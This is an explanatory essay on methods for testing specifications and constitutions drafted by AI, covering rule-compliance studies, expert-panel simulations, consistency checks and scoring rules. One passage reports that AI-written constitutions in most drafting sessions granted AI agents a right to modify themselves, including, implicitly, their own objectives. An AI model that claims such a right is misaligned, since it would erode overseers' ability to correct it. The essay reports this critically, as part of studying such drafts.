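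The trained models did best on specific cautions, winning about 63 per cent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 to 63 per cent on being careful with medical advice. They won only about 25 per cent on putting humanity first. It's hard to separate the effect of negative wording from that of specificity, because many of the positively worded principles were also vague. The models did worst on a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity.

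The trained models won 46 per cent of comparisons with the original model, averaged over all 58 principles, so the original model's answers fitted the constitution slightly better. But the trained models did better on a test of resistance to attempts to bypass safety rules, scoring 0.58 and 0.68 against the original's 0.45.

The model trained on the short list of 15 principles had the higher of those two safety scores. On a test of refusing harmful requests, it scored 0.69 and the model trained on the full list scored 0.70. If an AI had drafted the short list, comparing its clauses with the full list's would have given it a recall of 26 per cent, even though it worked about as well. This doesn't show that the other 43 principles are superfluous, because a larger model might make better use of them.

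### Two specifications and two models

When an assistant makes a bad decision, the specification may have recommended it, or the model may have departed from a good specification, and the results look the same. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, treats how good a rubric is and how faithfully a model applies it as separate questions. The two are easy to confuse in a test with one model.

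Having each of two models apply each of two specifications helps separate the effect of the specification from the effect of the model. In a hypothetical example, all four combinations handle the same 100 conversations about reluctant users. People who wrote neither specification judge the decisions without knowing which specification the model used. Other readers then check whether each bad decision followed the specification.

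| Specification and model | Good decisions | Bad, but followed the text | Bad, and departed from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel's, model 1** | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| **Panel's, model 2** | 70 | 4 | 26 |
| **AI's, model 1** | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| **AI's, model 2** | 78 | 14 | 8 |

The panel's specification scores 10 points higher than the AI's with model 1 but 8 points lower with model 2, so a researcher who tested only one model could conclude that either is better. Averaged over both models, the panel's scores 80 and the AI's 79, but they have different faults. The AI's specification leads both models into bad decisions when they follow it, so its content needs to change. Following the panel's rarely leads to bad decisions, but model 2 often fails to apply it, perhaps because it has too many exceptions. The panel could simplify the text, or the company could use a better model.

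The panel's lead changes by 18 points from one model to the other. If each lead has a standard error of 5 points, as in the earlier example with 100 cases, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the change is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 4 to 32 points, so a real study would need more cases. It should also run both models without any specification for comparison. If model 1 makes 79 good decisions unaided, the AI's specification has made almost no improvement to its decisions.

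If the judges are models, the researcher should vary them too. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model with five different judges and found that the choice of judge alone caused a substantial spread in the scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a criterion alone, without the answer being judged, predicts a judge's verdict better than chance. This may partly be because some criteria are easier to meet, but it means one specification could score higher just because of its wording. More encouragingly, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that rubrics optimised for one strong judge also worked with another.

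Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, applied a design of this kind to real specifications. They turned OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution into individual rules and tested each set on models from the company that wrote it, from its competitor and from unrelated companies. GPT-4o, by now an old model, failed 70.7 per cent of the strictest rules that applied to it in OpenAI's document. Of two Claude models tested on the equivalent rules in Anthropic's document, one failed none and the other failed 9.1 per cent.

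One document may be harder to follow than the other, so those figures don't show that Anthropic trains its models to follow instructions better. The unrelated models' scores can be used to correct for this difference. Suppose the unrelated models meet 70 per cent of the rules in a company's own document and 80 per cent of those in a competitor's, while the company's model meets 76 per cent and 83 per cent. The company's model scores lower on its own company's document, but it beats the unrelated models by 6 points there and by only 3 on the competitor's. After correcting for difficulty, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models follow their own company's specification better than the competitor's.

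The study's main judge was a Claude model, which could have favoured Anthropic. When two judges from other companies re-scored the answers, the models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's overall score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study measures only how well models comply. Finding out which document leads to better decisions would require independent judges to assess the answers without reference to either set of rules.

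## Tests that need no expert reference

All the comparisons in earlier sections need somebody to decide what a good answer is, but some faults can be found without that decision. For example, if an AI's draft has the assistant urge a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, but not mention an ambulance when the user gives the same facts in a different order, the draft is faulty whichever answer is right.

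A test of this sort checks a necessary condition for a good specification, which some bad ones also meet. A researcher therefore learns more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose half of all drafts are good, and 95 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones pass a consistency test. A draft then has a 61 per cent chance of being good if it passes, only slightly above the original 50 per cent, and an 11 per cent chance if it fails. If only 10 per cent of bad drafts passed, a draft that passed would have a 90 per cent chance of being good, so a test's usefulness depends on how many bad drafts it catches.

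### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) applies this logic to risks that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that an attacker with a given AI tool will produce working malware. One language model plays five experts with different backgrounds. Another instance of the same model summarises their anonymous estimates, which the five experts then revise.

Lorenz and Fritz argue that any reliable estimator must be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and that its estimates must improve when it gets relevant evidence and worsen when it loses that evidence. They treat agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence, because experts can be wrong.

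To check accuracy, they used three published benchmarks that record how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the remaining scores was off by 12 to 20 points.

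The correlation on one benchmark, BountyBench, makes the panel look better than it is because the benchmark mixes easy and hard types of task. Assigning every agent the average for the type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79, and within a type the panel's estimates correlated with the truth at only about 0.71. These runs also stopped after one round, so they don't show whether the discussion helps.

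For the evidence test, Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation dropped to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another, compared with 0.97 and 0.92 when the names were restored. (Guessing near the average of the remaining scores produces a negative correlation, because that average is lowest when the hidden score is highest.) Most of the gain came from restoring the agents' names, which suggests that the models might have memorised the published scores. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked for scores on one benchmark from memory alone, the models missed by 13 to 19 points, compared with less than 5 in the main test. The other two benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended.

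The panellists' estimates of uncertainty are the weak point. Each panellist gave a plausible range, but these ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals, yet guidance often depends on them. Suppose an assistant is meant to press the user when a symptom's danger exceeds 20 in 1,000. If a panel estimates the danger at 30 in 1,000, with a range from 22 to 38, the assistant should press. If a range that reflected the real uncertainty would start at 10, the case is much less clear.

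The comparison with human panels was most useful where the models and humans disagreed. In a ransomware study, both model panels put the average ransom far below the human experts' figure. The briefing gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five panellists on each model panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000, while the humans started from the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the humans'. Discussion had made the problem worse, because the one Opus panellist who had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the panel's average, explaining that it was an outlier.

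### Conditions that carry over to values

The accuracy test covers only the factual part of a clause, which Cooke's calibration questions already test. Settled moral cases come closest to value questions with known answers, but nearly everyone gets them right.

Tests of response to evidence transfer better, because people who disagree about a threshold can still agree on which way the evidence should move a decision. One person might press the user when the danger is above 1 in 1,000 and another only when it is above 1 in 50, but for both, raising the danger from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 should not make pressing less appropriate. A researcher can raise the danger step by step, keep everything else fixed, and look for a point where the draft switches from pressing to leaving the user alone. They can also delete the user's age and check whether the draft includes a question about it.

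This kind of test checks the direction of a change but not its size. Lorenz and Fritz had the same limitation on a factual question. When they gave GPT-5.1 newer measurements of the ice sheets, its estimates of future sea-level rise fell by 11 to 28 per cent, but they don't claim this was the right amount. Somebody also has to decide which details should matter. Most people would say a user's religion shouldn't affect how hard the assistant presses, but some would make an exception for a user who refuses treatment on religious grounds. Treating religion as irrelevant in a test means rejecting that exception.

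A model's decisions should also fit the beliefs it states. They don't if, for example, it puts the danger at 1 in 100, says it would press only above 1 in 50, and presses anyway. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests for such gaps that assume nothing about what the model values, so they work for models with any threshold. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They then checked whether the decision helped predict the true diagnosis after accounting for the stated probability. If it did, the model had used information that its stated probability left out. This happened in their clinical tasks, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

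Yamin and colleagues note that a model choosing both its probabilities and its decisions at random would pass this check, because a random decision predicts nothing. They therefore also require decisions to shift systematically with the stated probability. A model could meet both conditions and still have a very poor threshold.

### Another run and another model

A draft is a poor basis for a rule if it depends on when it was requested or which company's model produced it. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation. They wrote 60 short dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and asked five models to answer each one three times. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 0.

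| | Answered yes (%) | Same answer in all three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 44.4 | 85 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 42.4 | 100 |
| **GPT-5** | 38.9 | 95 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 38.9 | 90 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 16.7 | 100 |

Llama, a small, old model, never changed its answer, mostly because its answer was no in nearly every case. A model can easily be perfectly stable if its answers depend little on the details of the case. The temperature setting also favours stability, so ordinary users would probably see more variation.

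Different models agreed with one another less than each agreed with itself. Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79 per cent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.55. All five models answered 59 cases, and they disagreed on 27 of them. Llama was the only dissenter in 13 of those, so the four stronger models split on the other 14, or about one in four of the 59 cases.

Mitsuyama and colleagues had no reference answers and make no claim about which model was right. Even so, the models' disagreements limit how accurate they can be on average. If every case has one right answer, the five models' average accuracy is at most 88 per cent, which they would reach only if the majority was always right. This limit does not apply to cases where both answers are defensible, and the 18-word scenarios are too vague to rule such cases out. The models could also agree on an answer for different reasons. In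 two of seven sampled cases where every model said no, the main reasons differed materially.

Whole constitutions vary in the same way. Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 drafting sessions with six families of models. The resulting constitutions had a common core, and a ban on "digital slavery" was a red line in every session. But red lines and harms took up about 20 per cent of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini, compared with about 8 per cent of those from Mistral and Z-AI. Humans appeared in the constitutions of 13 sessions, and Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mentioned them. The choice of model therefore affected whether a constitution mentioned people as well as how it treated them, although the brief hadn't asked for such clauses.

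The order in which the characters spoke also mattered. The software happened to load them alphabetically by file name, so the digital-rights expert spoke first in every session. Of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to one character, 36 per cent came from this expert, while most of the others contributed about 15 per cent each. Rerunning the experiment in the same order would repeat the bias.

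Agreement between families doesn't guarantee quality either. In three quarters of the sessions, and in every family, the characters gave AI agents a right to modify themselves. Ricaud and Galushko think the models treated self-modification as a form of learning, for which human law offers a familiar template. The characters never distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting one's own objectives. Judged only on repeatability, this right would have been among the strongest parts of the constitutions.

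### Five samples are not five experts

Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, used three AI models from 2024 or earlier to repeat a Delphi study. In the original study, 24 experts had rated 180 statements about AI in pathology by 2030 on a scale from 1 to 7. The repeat took five samples per statement from each model, at three temperatures. A statement reached consensus if the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than one point. The experts reached consensus on 78.3 per cent of the statements, and the models on 83 to 100 per cent.

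At temperature 0, all three models reached consensus on every statement they rated enough times, as one would expect when the five outputs are nearly the same. Llama 3 had perfect consensus, yet its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46 per cent of the statements. Pantanowitz and colleagues caution that the samples are not independent expert opinions and that higher consensus reflects a model's internal consistency, not greater validity. They also note that the models may have seen the original study. Since the statements are forecasts for 2030, researchers will eventually be able to score the experts and the models against what happened.

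Repeated samples are so similar because they come from the same training. If the training data exaggerate how fast hospitals adopt new technology, every sample will tend to be too optimistic, and averaging them won't help. When the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.9 between samples, five samples are worth 1.09 independent judges and a thousand are worth 1.11. If the correlation between experts is 0.2, then 24 experts are worth 4.3. Experts read the same journals, so they aren't independent either, but they have much further to go before another opinion becomes useless.

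Giving the samples different personas adds some variety, though less than changing the model. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that first-round answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models with the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. A researcher who wants to know how uncertain an AI's answer is should therefore compare models before any discussion.

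### People without a settled view

An AI that drafts a specification from what people say depends on their answers being stable too. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often aren't. People answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The risk is especially high for abstract principles. Most people would endorse both "respect users' choices" and "protect users' safety" without having considered a user with chest pain who refuses help.

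One way to test whether someone holds a firm view is to ask them the same question in two wordings, some time apart. For instance, a researcher could ask whether the assistant should "accept a user's decision not to see a doctor" and later whether it should "stop urging a user who has decided not to see a doctor". The researcher has to compare each person's answers, because the totals can match even when many people change their minds. Suppose 80 per cent agree with each wording. If those are firm views, almost everyone will give the same answer to both. If each person answers at random, with an 80 per cent chance of agreeing each time, only 68 per cent will (0.8² + 0.2²).

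Ghafouri and colleagues made such comparisons in existing data, in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Most ratings were reasonably steady, with about 71 per cent of the paired ratings within 15 points of each other. Three pairs is a small sample, and some people might see a real difference between wordings that the researchers treated as equivalent.

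When the team removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of the requests. More consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. This may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering by consistency could favour strict raters over thoughtful ones.

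The test also misses cases where people understand a word differently but each use it consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can give steady answers while interpreting the question differently. To detect this, a researcher has to ask them what they meant or have them apply the principle to cases.

### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

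An expert should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it is repeated. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides a judge's discrimination between different cases by their inconsistency on repeated ones, so a high score requires both discrimination and consistency. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* presents the index as a promising way to identify experts where no correct answers exist.

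Suppose three judges each rate four cases twice, scoring from 1 to 9 how appropriate it is to urge the user to see a doctor.

| Danger in the case | Steady judge | Erratic judge | Upside-down judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 5** | 9, 8 | 9, 6 | 1, 2 |
| **1 in 50** | 7, 6 | 8, 4 | 3, 4 |
| **1 in 500** | 3, 4 | 5, 2 | 7, 6 |
| **1 in 5,000** | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 9, 8 |
| **Index** | 38.7 | 2.6 | 38.7 |

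The steady judge's averages for the four cases are 8.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5, around an overall average of 5. Discrimination is the variance between these averages multiplied by the number of ratings per case:

2 × (3.5² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 3.5²) / 3 ≈ 19.3

Inconsistency is the average variance within a case. Two ratings one point apart have a variance of 0.5, so the index is 19.3 / 0.5 ≈ 38.7.

The upside-down judge gets the same score, even though he urges the safest users and leaves the others alone. The erratic judge scores far lower, despite ranking the cases sensibly. An AI grader might turn the scale upside down, though no doctor would. The rubric that deducted points for good advice to a woman in labour would make a grader repeat the same error every time. A judge who rates cases by the length of the user's message would also score well.

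The test needs to be modified for models. A model that gives the same rating each time it sees a case at temperature 0 has no inconsistency, so its index is infinite if it distinguishes between any two cases. Rewording the case for the second rating makes the test harder to pass by repetition alone.

Evidence that the index identifies experts is mixed. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. Index scores were unrelated to flying experience and didn't differ significantly between the three groups. This doesn't refute the index, because experience is a poor guide to judgment in other fields too, but it gives no reason to trust a high score by itself.

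### Bayesian truth serum and reciprocal scoring

Two other scores use what judges expect of one another. Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

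Here the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group of experts would press the user and 40 per cent would leave the user alone, but all predicted a split of 75 to 25. Those who would press the user receive a score of ln(0.60 / 0.75) ≈ −0.22, and the others receive ln(0.40 / 0.25) ≈ 0.47. A second component of the score rewards accurate predictions, and it is the same for everyone in this example because they all predicted the same split.

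The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who would leave the user alone usually expects that view to be more common than other people expect, and so expects to score best by stating it. The method requires assumptions about the beliefs people share before they answer, but *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports that later research found it made people more honest in online surveys. It could help with experts who hide an unpopular view, but it doesn't show that the view is right. In the example, the minority scores better because it is larger than expected, and it would get the same score if its reasons were bad.

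Karger and colleagues propose a method called reciprocal scoring. The researcher divides forecasters with good track records into two separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions win larger prizes. If the other group's members are good forecasters who try hard, the best strategy is to work out the true answer, because they will probably reach it too.

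Forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as forecasters offered a prize for being right, on questions whose answers later became known. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no such incentive. The team then used the method to rank 13 pandemic policies by their effect on deaths, which no one could check directly against a record.

Karger and colleagues also describe how the method can fail. In their example, three people win only if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, but they would also win if they all answered 0 without doing any. This lazy solution disappears if they all know that at least one of them always works hard, and they all expect careful work to lead to the same number. Private information is another problem, because a forecaster gains nothing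 from using a fact that the other group will miss. Large groups reduce this problem because someone is more likely to find the fact. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent.

This method lacks its usual support when applied to values, because nobody has a track record of correct thresholds and careful people may not converge. An expert who would rate pressing the user as 3, but expects the other panel's median to be 7, does best by answering 7. If both panels underestimate how much patients dislike being nagged, the method rewards whoever predicts that mistake most accurately.

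The method is still useful for finding out why an AI disagrees with a panel. Before the panel's votes become public, a researcher can ask the model to predict the panel's median rating for each case and, in a separate conversation, to give its own rating. If it predicts 3 and the panel's median is 7, it may have missed something the experts all saw. If it predicts 7 but rates the case 3 itself, ignorance of expert opinion doesn't explain the difference, and its reasons are worth examining.
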